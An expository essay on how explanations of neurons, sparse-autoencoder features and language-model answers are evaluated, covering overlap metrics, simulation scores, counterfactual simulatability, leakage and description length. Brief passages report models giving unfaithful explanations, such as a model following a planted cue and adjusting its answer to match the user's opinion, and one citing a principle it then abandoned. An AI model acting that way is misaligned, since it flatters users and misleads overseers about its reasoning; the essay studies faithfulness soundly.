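Suppose a neuron is active for 100 of 100,000 inputs, and an explanation covers exactly those 100. Its accuracy, F1 and IoU are all 1. If we broaden the explanation to cover another 100 inputs, half of the inputs it covers are wrong. F1 falls to 0.67 and IoU to 0.5, but accuracy falls only to 0.999, because the explanation still correctly excludes the other 99,800 inputs. An explanation that covered no inputs would also have an accuracy of 0.999.

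For a neuron that matches its concept exactly, doubling the labels lowers accuracy by the share of inputs that activate the neuron, so accuracy falls less when activations are rarer. F1 always falls by a third and IoU by a half. A cut-off lower than 0.001 would let accuracy pass for this neuron, but accuracy would still fail for a neuron with rare enough activations, so the choice of cut-off doesn't explain the failure.

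Most of the failing measures, including AUC, have this problem. AUC is the probability that the explanation fits a random activating input better than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. Two of the 18 measures were borderline. One passed with some settings but not others, and the other failed only when the simulated neuron was active for about half of all inputs.

Sparse autoencoders make the problem worse because their features are rarely active by design. One of the autoencoders that van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) trained in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* has 65,536 features, with about 160 active on each token, so the average feature is active on about 0.24% of tokens.

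Adding labels at random is an artificial way to broaden a concept, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested real categories from WordNet, a database of how word meanings relate, on neurons from an image classifier. All five successful measures passed again. Some of the others detected real broader categories more often than random additions (AUC fell for 52% of neurons instead of 17%) but still failed. They probably did better because a broader category often has far more than twice as many members.

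Passing both tests doesn't make a measure reliable. Cosine similarity passes both, but when the researchers added 1 to every activation of one set of neurons, it barely distinguished correct explanations from incorrect ones, while the other measures didn't change. Adding a constant doesn't affect the network's function, because the next layer can cancel it. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the averages.

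### Testing on the strongest activations

The most common way to have people check an explanation is to show them the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and ask whether the explanation fits. This way, nobody has to label the thousands of inputs that leave the neuron inactive. But it measures only recall, so raters who saw the two dogs and the cat would have no reason to give "animal" a lower score. As far as Oikarinen and colleagues know, no study with human raters has used a measure that passes both tests.

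Automated evaluation began with a similar bias. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They graded the explanations by *simulation*, in which a language model uses an explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Predicting activations for a lot of text takes a lot of compute, so they used a small sample that combined texts with very strong activations and random texts.

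The same year, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested these explanations more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron is active for all inputs that refer to the concept and for no others. Even the explanations with the highest confidence in GPT-4's evaluation had high error rates.

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to sampling. Correlation passes both of their tests when the inputs are a random sample, but it fails the extra labels test when half of the sample consists of the strongest activations. The effect depends on how rare the activations are. When the labels doubled, correlation on the biased sample fell in 92.8% of trials for simulated neurons active on a tenth of all inputs, but in 2.7% for neurons active on one input in a thousand.

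We can see why with a hypothetical neuron that responds only to dogs. Suppose 0.2% of the pictures in a large collection show dogs and 2% show animals of any kind. The explanation "animal" is then wrong for nine out of ten of the pictures it covers, and its correlation with the neuron over the whole collection is 0.31. Now suppose we test it on only the 25 pictures with the strongest activations, all of dogs, plus 25 random pictures. In about 64% of such samples, none of the random pictures shows an animal other than a dog, so "animal" has a correlation of 1.

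One remedy is to give each random picture more weight, since it stands for many others. This removes the sampling bias on average, but it can't help much with only 25 random pictures, because most samples would still contain no bears or monkeys to expose the mistake. The sample has to be large enough to include the cases a too-general explanation would get wrong.

Another remedy is to measure recall and precision separately. Raters can measure recall with little effort from the strong activations. For precision, an evaluator can have a model generate new inputs that fit the explanation, such as pictures of many kinds of animals, and count how many activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues used generated text for precision and existing text for recall, then combined the two into an F1 score. Using only generated inputs would introduce the opposite bias, since "dog" would score as well as "pet".

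### Neurons with known functions

Deleting and adding labels shows whether a measure's score changes when a correct explanation is altered, but not whether the measure scores that explanation above many others. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on neurons whose function they already knew. In an image classifier, for example, each neuron in the final layer responds to one of the network's classes.

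They scored every neuron against every candidate explanation and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. They summarised the result with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every correct pair outscores every incorrect pair and close to 0 if the scores are random.

| Measure | Average result |
| --- | --- |
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
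| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation, with half the sample from the strongest activations | 0.66 |

Correlation did best, probably because it doesn't need a cut-off between active and inactive. With biased sampling, it lost its advantage and scored slightly below recall, which fits the view that the biased version mostly measures recall.

Precision did almost as well as F1 despite failing the missing labels test. This may be because most of the incorrect candidates were unrelated to the neuron's function rather than narrower versions of it, in which case this comparison provides little evidence about excess detail. Neurons in the final layer may also differ from those in earlier layers, which are usually the ones researchers want to explain. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore place less weight on this comparison than on the two label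 tests.

### How much the procedure moves the score

Even a sound measure is of little use if its result changes with arbitrary choices about how to run it. Van der Ben and colleagues examined this problem for sparse autoencoders in two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. A third language model, Gemini Flash, read texts that strongly activated a feature, wrote an explanation of the feature, and then scored that explanation. GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations only when the researchers compared writers.

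Besides simulation, the evaluation used three other measures. In *detection*, the scorer reads an explanation and decides which of 20 texts activate the feature. Ten are the texts with the strongest activations, and ten are random texts that don't activate it. The score is the AUC, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Fuzzing* is similar, but the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked within a text. *Purity* measures whether the texts with the highest activations are the ones that express the concept.

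The researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time, and in a separate comparison they changed the type of autoencoder. The table shows the range of average scores on Pythia.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw of example texts (5 draws) | −0.12 to 0.52 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Source of the texts (4 collections) | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.69 |
| Model that wrote the explanation (2 models) | 0.74 to 0.75 | 0.64 in both cases |
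| Wording of the explanation (original and 3 paraphrases) | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.66 to 0.67 |
| Type of autoencoder (3 types) | 0.60 to 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.68 |

Researchers often compare simulation scores from different papers to decide which type of autoencoder has more interpretable features. In the first row, drawing new texts changed the average simulation score about four times as much as switching the type of autoencoder did, which suggests that such comparisons could be meaningless. Van der Ben and colleagues estimate that the draw of texts accounted for at least half of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

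Differences between the explanations caused little of the variation in simulation scores. For one feature, all five draws produced nearly identical explanations, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Their detection score was 0.65 every time.

However, the effect of the draw looks too regular to be ordinary sampling noise. Each average covers about 240 features, so if chance had picked the texts separately for each feature, the five averages should have differed by only a few hundredths. They differed by up to 0.65. The five draws also came in the same order on Apertus, a different model with different features, where the averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.46. Each draw seems to have shifted the scores of most features together, possibly because the program picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list of texts.

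The simulation prompt may also have added noise. The paper describes a prediction for every token, but its printed prompt specifies one number per text, and a correlation over a few texts would be very unstable. So simulation scores from other labs may depend less on the draw than these figures suggest.

Changing the source of the texts is a more ordinary choice, but it affects the scores of individual features even where the averages look stable. For simulation on Pythia, lasting differences between features accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores when the source changed, compared with 86% when only the wording changed. Some of this sensitivity to source is legitimate, because a feature that responds to program code should score differently on an encyclopedia. But even between two general collections of web text, the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped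 no more than chance would predict.

The choice of examples also affects how general an explanation is, before anyone grades it. Van der Ben and colleagues cite work by Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues, who found that a model shown only the strongest activations writes concise, specific explanations that fail to describe the weaker ones. Examples from the whole range of activations can instead make explanations too broad.

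Detection was the most stable measure overall, but van der Ben and colleagues say that they studied only stability, not accuracy. Detection compares the strongest activations with a few random texts, a design that doesn't reveal when an explanation is too general. For the hypothetical dog neuron, the explanation "animal" would get a perfect detection score in most samples, however often the evaluator repeated the test.

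A feature in Apertus shows the danger. Its explanation was "headings, titles, or introductory sections" when the texts came from a general collection, attributed statements and beliefs when they came from Wikipedia, and assembly language when they came from a library of code. The simulation scores were 0.68, 0.82 and 0.82. Three explanations with so little in common can't each be a good general account of the feature, though Van der Ben and colleagues present this as a case of stable scores. Each may describe the part of the feature's behaviour that appears in one collection, or the scores may mean very little. Testing each explanation on the other two collections would help show which.

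### What the counts leave out

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. If a neuron responds equally often to pets and to teapots, the explanation "pet" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, and the best explanation is "pet or teapot". Franklin-Hall's complaint about lists concerned explanations of a single peck, but a list may correctly describe what activates a neuron in general.

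Precision and recall don't limit the length of the list. "Picture 1, picture 2 or picture 3" has a perfect IoU on the six pictures and explains nothing. Evaluators can rule out such answers by grading explanations on inputs that weren't used to write them, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend. But a list of 200 real concepts could still do well on new inputs unless the evaluator also took its length into account.

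The counts can't measure vagueness directly either, because someone must first decide whether the explanation applies to each input. Suppose the explanation for the pets neuron is "friendly-looking animals". A rater who thinks the monkey looks friendly, along with the dogs and the cat, would get an IoU of 0.75, while a rater who accepts only the dogs would get 0.67. Both calculations are correct, but the raters disagree about what the explanation means. Taking the majority view of several raters would give a single figure but hide that disagreement.

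When a language model supplies the labels, its mistakes affect the score. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges often gave credit to answers just for being on the right topic. A scorer that did the same would apply an explanation too broadly, so even an exact explanation could lose precision. Van der Ben and colleagues used the same scorer, Gemini Flash, throughout, so their results don't show how much the scores depend on the choice of scorer. The label tests avoided the problem by using labels already known to be correct, which researchers seldom have for neurons in the middle of a network.

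Finally, an explanation can describe perfectly what activates a neuron without describing how the neuron affects the network's output. A neuron that is active for every picture of a pet might not influence the network's answer. To test this, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes accordingly. Huang and colleagues did this for the GPT-2 XL neurons, treating each explanation as a claim that the network uses the neuron to represent the concept. They found that the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the explanations implied. Oikarinen and colleagues consider effects on the output just as important as activating inputs, and suggest that a neuron may need a separate explanation for each.

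## Testing what an explanation lets a reader predict

An evaluator has no ready-made list of cases to count when a language model explains one of its answers in a few sentences. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests such explanations by having a reader use them to predict the model's answers to new questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

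In one real example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because it contains bacon and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't.

Researchers call this property of an explanation *simulatability*, and they call the new questions *counterfactuals*. The test has four steps:

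1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes new questions to which the explanation seems relevant.
3. A reader, who may be a person or another language model, infers the first model's answer to each new question, or reports that the explanation doesn't settle it.
4. The evaluator puts the new questions to the first model and compares its answers with the predictions.

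Readers can disagree about which questions an explanation settles. Some annotators thought an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans settled whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it showed how to answer such questions. Chen and colleagues therefore ask whether the explanation, combined with common sense, logically implies an answer. By this test, "omnivores can use chopsticks" settles whether pigs can use chopsticks, but "omnivores can eat meat" does not.

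### Simulation precision and generality

*Simulation precision* is the share of settled questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer, much like the precision of a neuron description. *Simulation generality* measures how varied the settled questions are:

generality = 1 − average of α(q, q′)

Here α is the similarity of two questions, from 0 to 1, and the average covers all pairs of settled questions. Chen and colleagues tried three versions of α. One version divides the number of content words the two questions share by the total number of distinct content words across both.

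Suppose a model answers that a car can't hold a bend of 50 metres' radius at 60 km/h on ice. It might give any of these explanations:

- **Vague:** "That would be unwise in such conditions."
- **Narrow:** "On ice, 60 km/h or more is too fast for a bend of 50 metres."
- **Sweeping:** "No car can hold a bend on ice."
- **Well pitched:** "A car slides once its speed passes √(μgr), and μ is about 0.1 on ice and 0.7 on dry asphalt."

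The table shows what a reader would predict for six new questions about whether a car can hold a bend. A dash means the explanation doesn't settle the question. For simplicity, α is the share of the three particulars (radius, surface and speed) that two questions have in common.

| New question | Model's answer | Vague | Narrow | Sweeping | Well pitched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m, ice, 80 km/h | No | – | No | No | No |
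| 50 m, ice, 70 km/h | No | – | No | No | No |
| 50 m, ice, 20 km/h | Yes | – | – | No | Yes |
| 50 m, dry, 60 km/h | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| 200 m, ice, 60 km/h | No | – | – | No | No |
| 200 m, dry, 100 km/h | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| **Precision** | | undefined | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| **Generality** | | undefined | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The narrow and well-pitched explanations have equal precision, so we need generality to tell them apart. Precision also depends on the model's answers, not on the facts. If the model had wrongly answered that a car could hold the wider icy bend at 60 km/h, the well-pitched explanation's precision would fall to 0.83, even though its physics is correct.

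The vague explanation gets no score, which is a weakness of the method. An evaluator who averages precision over many explanations would leave it out, and a vague explanation that settled one easy question would get a perfect score. Reporting the share of new questions that each explanation settles would fix this. In the example, the shares are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Generality can't replace this share, because it measures how varied the settled questions are, not how many there are. An explanation that settles two very different questions scores higher on generality than one that settles a hundred similar ones.

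### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, on two tasks. One, StrategyQA, consists of yes/no questions that require several facts. The other task was to choose which of two replies people had preferred, as a reward model does.

On StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. On the preference task, it was 85–86% for GPT-3.5 and 92–93% for GPT-4. Precision did not clearly depend on whether the model wrote its explanation before or after answering. Guessing would give 50% because each question had two possible answers, and the researchers considered 80% low. They did not measure how well readers would have predicted the answers without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed.

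The measure can at least detect very bad explanations. When the researchers made a model defend the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

Precision had almost no correlation with human ratings of plausibility (0.012), even though different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to win human approval may not make their explanations more predictive. They may well be right, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because each explanation's precision depended on perhaps six settled questions. Chance alone could easily shift precision by 15 percentage points, and noise of that size pulls any correlation towards zero.

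The correlation between precision and generality was also near zero, at 0.05 or less. The same noise affects this result, but there is no sign that more general explanations were less reliable.

### Predicting a summary or a piece of advice

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, define a prediction as a set of allowed outputs, because no reader can predict the exact wording of a news summary. If a model explains that its summaries should include the key event, a reader can predict that its summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony. The prediction is correct if the summary mentions the ceremony, whatever its wording.

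The researchers could not list every summary an explanation allows, so they had GPT-4 Turbo break each explanation into small points, such as "key event" and "quotes". An explanation lets a reader predict the model's summary of a new article if the article contains every point. Its precision is the share of those points that appear in the summary. For medical advice, they separated the patient's details, which had to appear in the new question, from the suggestions, which had to appear in the new answer.

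The table shows the results from human checkers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the explanations, and the ranges cover explanations written either before or after the answer.

| | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations correctly broken into points | 96% | 57% |
| New inputs that the explanation settled | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Precision | 0.81–0.89 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Generality | 0.49–0.52 | 0.20–0.26 |

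Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed a similar gap between the tasks when GPT-4 Turbo did the checking. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the method suits tasks that depend on skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge. Medical advice, for example, can change completely with one new fact. Someone with chest pain during exercise might be advised to warm up properly, but if they mention a new high-caffeine supplement, the advice might be to stop taking it.

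The news results are less impressive than they look. The prompt included an instruction to keep explanations of summaries abstract and a warning of a heavy penalty for specifics, which probably made the explanations more general. Almost any news summary also mentions the key event, so a reader would expect this without an explanation.

The medical scores may be too low partly because some points were sorted wrongly. The researchers concluded that the low scores came from the model departing from its explanations, because precision was 1.00 when the model could see its explanation while writing the new output. But a model copying from its explanation would probably repeat the wrongly sorted points too, so this check doesn't rule out sorting errors as part of the cause.

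### Subtracting what the reader already knew

A reader who knows the subject can often predict a model's answer without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models acted as the readers and predicted the outputs of small classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a biography. The researchers chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, and a reader who always gave the true label would therefore score 0.5. On several datasets, readers who had seen only the task description and class names scored above 0.7, so they must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

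Adding explanations changed few of these predictions. For "dentist", one method's explanation listed dental degrees and teeth as evidence in favour, while another's listed professors and doctorates as evidence against. Readers averaged 0.712 with either method. The readers were fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, and a stronger reader might make better use of an explanation.

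The usual remedy is to have the reader predict twice, with and without the explanation, and to count only the improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide this improvement by the most that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 33%, because the explanation removed a third of the errors. The reader has to make a prediction every time, so even a vague explanation can now be tested. It barely changes accuracy, so its gain is about zero.

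Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions on topics such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Five other language models acted as readers. Every model's explanations improved the readers' predictions, with normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5% (3.8 to 10.8 percentage points before normalising). Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

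Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

The evidence that such explanations help people is much weaker. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to variations on StrategyQA questions. With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Yet average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The researchers say a persuasive detail drew one volunteer away from a correct prediction. The volunteer wrote that the explanation had compared mail carriers with people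 in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

In the same study, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger LLM judge and 30 for a weaker one. Some of this gain may come from allowing the judges to decline to guess. Without an explanation, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one type of question, which is worse than random guessing, so declining probably counted as a mistake. The judges also matched the volunteers' yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time, so their gains are a poor guide to how much a person would benefit.

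### How fine the detail should be

This kind of test can also compare levels of detail. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small language models answered questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some of the explanations drew on an attribution method, which estimates how much each part of the passage influenced the answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5-mini's accuracy across the three models.

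| Explanation | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and the key words in it | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| A fluent rewriting of the influential evidence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's own explanation, written after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

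Pointing out the key words within a sentence helped the reader predict less than the sentence alone did, although people in the landslide experiment liked added detail. Giving three sentences instead of one did help, raising the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

Fluent wording added little. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the rewriter had to fit the evidence into one concise sentence and may have dropped something useful.

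### Explanations that give away the answer

In older tests, the reader had to predict the answer being explained, so an explanation could succeed by restating it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) counted an explanation as leaking if a reader could work out the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. Human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. Discarding the leaking explanations would leave very little to study, and Hase and colleagues don't consider leaking a fault in itself.

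An explanation leaks when it gives away the answer the reader is supposed to predict. To adjust for this, evaluators can calculate the reader's average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two results with equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and the reader gains 40 points on average from those and nothing from the other ten. The ordinary average is 36 points, and the adjusted score is 20. The adjustment reduces the credit for leaking explanations but doesn't remove it, even though they may have done nothing except give the answer away.

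Asking new questions avoids most of this problem, especially when the reader already knows the original answer in both conditions. But leaks can still occur in other forms. Some researchers replace class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0" to stop readers relying on prior knowledge. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only linked each label to its real name. It outscored every genuine method of the same kind, even though it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including a deliberately leaky explanation like this in every such test, to see whether the real ones do any better.

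New questions can also be too close to the original. In an example from the study of Wikipedia passages, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning about its original answer already included the fact that the passage doesn't mention that office, so the reader had little left to infer.

### Who chooses the new questions

In the study with volunteers, explanations raised accuracy by six points when the new question added background facts, but lowered it by two points when GPT-3.5 had written the question freely. These differences are uncertain because there were only 100 predictions for each type of question, but they show how an evaluator's choice of questions could make the same explanations look helpful or useless.

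Mayne and colleagues argue that a new question can be too close to the original or too far from it. A question that changes only one thing can't show whether the explanation captures how several factors combine. One that is too remote tests the model's factual knowledge. For example, a model might compare the weights of a hummingbird and a pea and conclude that the hummingbird is heavier. Asking it whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mainly tests whether it can give the weight of a dollar bill.

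They avoid medically impossible patients by using real records, such as those of two patients who differ in at most two features. The results still varied widely by subject, from an average normalised gain of 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes, so a single figure for how well a model explains itself depends heavily on the mix of subjects. It is probably fairest to draw new questions from the situations in which people will use the model, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

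### Whether the stated reason was the real one

Successful predictions don't prove that the model used the reason it gave. Suppose the driving software's log line is wrong, and the software sets its speed from the weather forecast instead of the road sensors. A reader who believes the log will still predict the speed correctly whenever the forecast and the sensors agree. To expose the mistake, an evaluator needs cases where the two differ.

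Mayne and colleagues tested the related worry that any sensible explanation might help, regardless of which model wrote it. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Across the five families, the substitutes produced between 88% and 95% of the original gain.

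Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining advantage, which was statistically clear in every family, and take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. It could have a simpler cause, since a model that gives cholesterol more weight than age will probably do so both when it diagnoses a patient and when it explains the diagnosis, without observing its own reasoning. Most of the gain seems to come from information about the task that another capable model could also supply.

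A stronger test is to insert a possible influence and check whether it changes the answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model's answer changes when the cue is removed, the cue influenced the answer, and reasoning that doesn't mention it has left out a cause. The test doesn't confirm the other reasons the model gave.

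### Training models to be predictable

Hase and Potts also used the test as a training signal. A reader model receives a question, the model's reasoning and its answer, then predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the question. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the reader model predicts correctly. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the successful versions and less likely to produce the failed ones.

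For cues, they scored the reader on how well it caught answers that a cue had changed without raising false alarms about unchanged ones. The score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On one of them, the reader caught 87% of the changed answers after training, up from 12%, and false alarms stayed below 3%. The training doesn't stop a model from following cues. In one example, the model reasoned that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's opinion.

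Predictions on more general questions improved far less, by about two points. Hase and Potts had selected questions on which the reader and the model disagreed, so that the reader couldn't rely on its own knowledge. They also gave a second reader the model's answer without the reasoning. This reader also improved on two of the four datasets, which means that the model's answers had become easier to predict and its reasoning no more informative.

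The training also did not carry over from one setting to the other. It raised the score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning without rewriting, the average length of the reasoning rose from 137 words to 187. With rewriting, the average was 133 words, and the reader did better on unfamiliar cues (81%, compared with about 67% without rewriting), so the extra words weren't necessary.

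## Weighing added information against length

Precision, recall and simulatability all ignore length, so a list of 200 concepts or ten pages of reasoning can score as well as a single sentence. *Minimum description length* (MDL) charges for length by treating the explanation as part of a message. A sender tells a receiver which inputs activate a neuron, first by stating an explanation and then by correcting the mistakes the receiver would make by relying on it. The best explanation is the one that makes the whole message shortest. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives the usual formula, which it credits to Jorma Rissanen and Peter Grünwald:

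total cost = L(M) + L(D|M)

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation M, and L(D|M) is the number needed to specify the data D to someone who already has M.

### One price for both kinds of error

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs activate a neuron, and the sender and receiver share a list of 1,024 one-word labels, so each label takes 10 bits to send (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Specifying which k of n items are chosen takes log₂ C(n, k) bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

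| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits to correct it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact label | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Label covering 200 inputs, including all the active ones | 10 | log₂ C(200, 100) ≈ 196 | 206 |
| Label covering only 60 of the active inputs | 10 | log₂ C(940, 40) ≈ 235 | 245 |
| List of every active input | log₂ C(1000, 100) ≈ 464 | 0 | 464 |

(The totals leave out the few bits needed to say how many mistakes there are.)

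With the label that is too broad, the sender has to specify which 100 of the 200 inputs it covers are active. With the one that is too narrow, the sender has to specify which 40 of the 940 inputs it leaves out are active. Both corrections are measured in bits, so evaluators don't have to choose how to weigh precision against recall. The resulting ranking can differ from that of an overlap measure such as F1. Here the narrow label has the higher F1, 0.75 against 0.67, but the broad label ranks higher under MDL because it takes about six bits to find each missing input and only about two to remove each wrongly included one.

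A second word would add 10 bits. It would save 62 bits if it narrowed the broad label from 200 inputs to 150 without losing any active ones, but none if it excluded nothing. MDL therefore penalises padding without anyone having to list the irrelevant facts in advance. The list of 200 concepts would take 2,000 bits, over four times as many as listing the active inputs.

How much detail is worth stating depends on the number of cases. With a million inputs and the same share active, listing the active ones would take about 469,000 bits, and an explanation using 200 accurate concepts would be much shorter. With very few cases, even a good rule may take more bits to state than it saves. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025), which uses a closely related measure, gives an example of a rule that takes 12.1 bits to state, after which describing three training examples takes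 another 5.4 bits. Picking those three directly from the ten possible examples and labelling each one true or false would take only about 10 bits.

MDL does not distinguish vagueness from generality. Suppose a vague label leaves the receiver thinking that each of 200 inputs has a 50% chance of being active. Specifying which ones are active then takes one bit per input, or 200 bits. This is almost the same as the 196 bits needed with the definite label that is too broad.

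Evaluators can also calculate a description length from a series of predictions. A model predicts each case in turn and learns from the result before predicting the next. Each prediction adds −log₂ p bits to the total, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct outcome. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses this method to test explanations that highlight the important parts of a text. The sooner a model learns to predict outcomes from the highlights, the lower the total.

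### Information beyond the restated answer

An explanation of a single answer has no thousand cases to correct, so an evaluator needs another way to measure what it conveys. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare it with a vacuous explanation that only joins the question and answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train two language models to produce the answer, one from the vacuous sentence alone and one from that sentence and the explanation. The score is

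REV = log P(y | r, b) − log P′(y | b)

where y is the answer, r is the explanation, b is the vacuous sentence, and P and P′ are the two models' probabilities. Suppose the vacuous sentence gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5, and adding that cold slows decay raises it to 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, the explanation adds 0.85 bits. An explanation that only restates the answer scores about zero, and one that points to a different answer scores below zero.

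On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, human-written explanations averaged 0.79. Explanations by a model that knew the right answer averaged 0.78, and those by two models that also had to choose the answer averaged 0.58 and 0.56. Crowdworkers ranked the four kinds in the same order. Two older measures, including the leakage-adjusted one from the previous section, gave vacuous sentences high scores.

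REV doesn't measure whether an explanation is true or supports the right answer. Of two early language models, LaMDA had a higher average REV score for its explanations than GPT-3 (0.99 versus 0.92), although LaMDA answered only 59% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 77%. REV also doesn't penalize length, so a padded explanation can score as well as a concise one if the padding doesn't affect the evaluating model's output.

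Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found a more basic problem with REV. On the yes/no questions of StrategyQA, relevant facts supplied by people scored −0.038, while a sentence that merely stated the answer scored 0.147. REV's correlation with human ratings of individual explanations was only 0.05. Their method, RORA, identifies words that give the answer away, has a model rewrite them to suit each possible answer, and trains the evaluator to ignore them. Under RORA, the facts scored 0.115 and the bare answer 0.038. The correlation with human ratings rose to 0.36, which is still too weak for grading individual explanations.

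Some later measures are simpler and easier to fool. *Chart-RVR* (2025) calculates how much an explanation raises the log-probability that a large off-the-shelf model gives to the right answer about a chart. This avoids training an evaluator, but it doesn't compare the explanation with a vacuous one, so an explanation that only states the answer can earn credit. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), GPT-4o lists the information an explanation adds, and the explanation counts as informative if the list isn't empty, even if everything on it is irrelevant.

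Measures of added information may also favour length. Across seven datasets, *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.895 between the usable information in explanations and their average length. However, the information values for five of the datasets are within 0.005 of zero, so the correlation depends mostly on the other two. One of those consists of mathematics problems, which may need longer explanations.

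### Trimming an explanation

The *information bottleneck* puts a price on what an explanation keeps. It looks for a compressed version t of some material x that still carries information about a target z, by minimising

β·I(x; t) − I(t; z)

I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, and β is the price of each bit kept from x.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, used the information bottleneck to edit explanations. In their version, x is a draft by a large language model, z is the question with its answer, and t is a set of internal vectors from which a smaller model writes a new explanation. They trained the smaller model to restore human-written explanations that they had damaged, for example by repeating phrases or adding inessential sentences.

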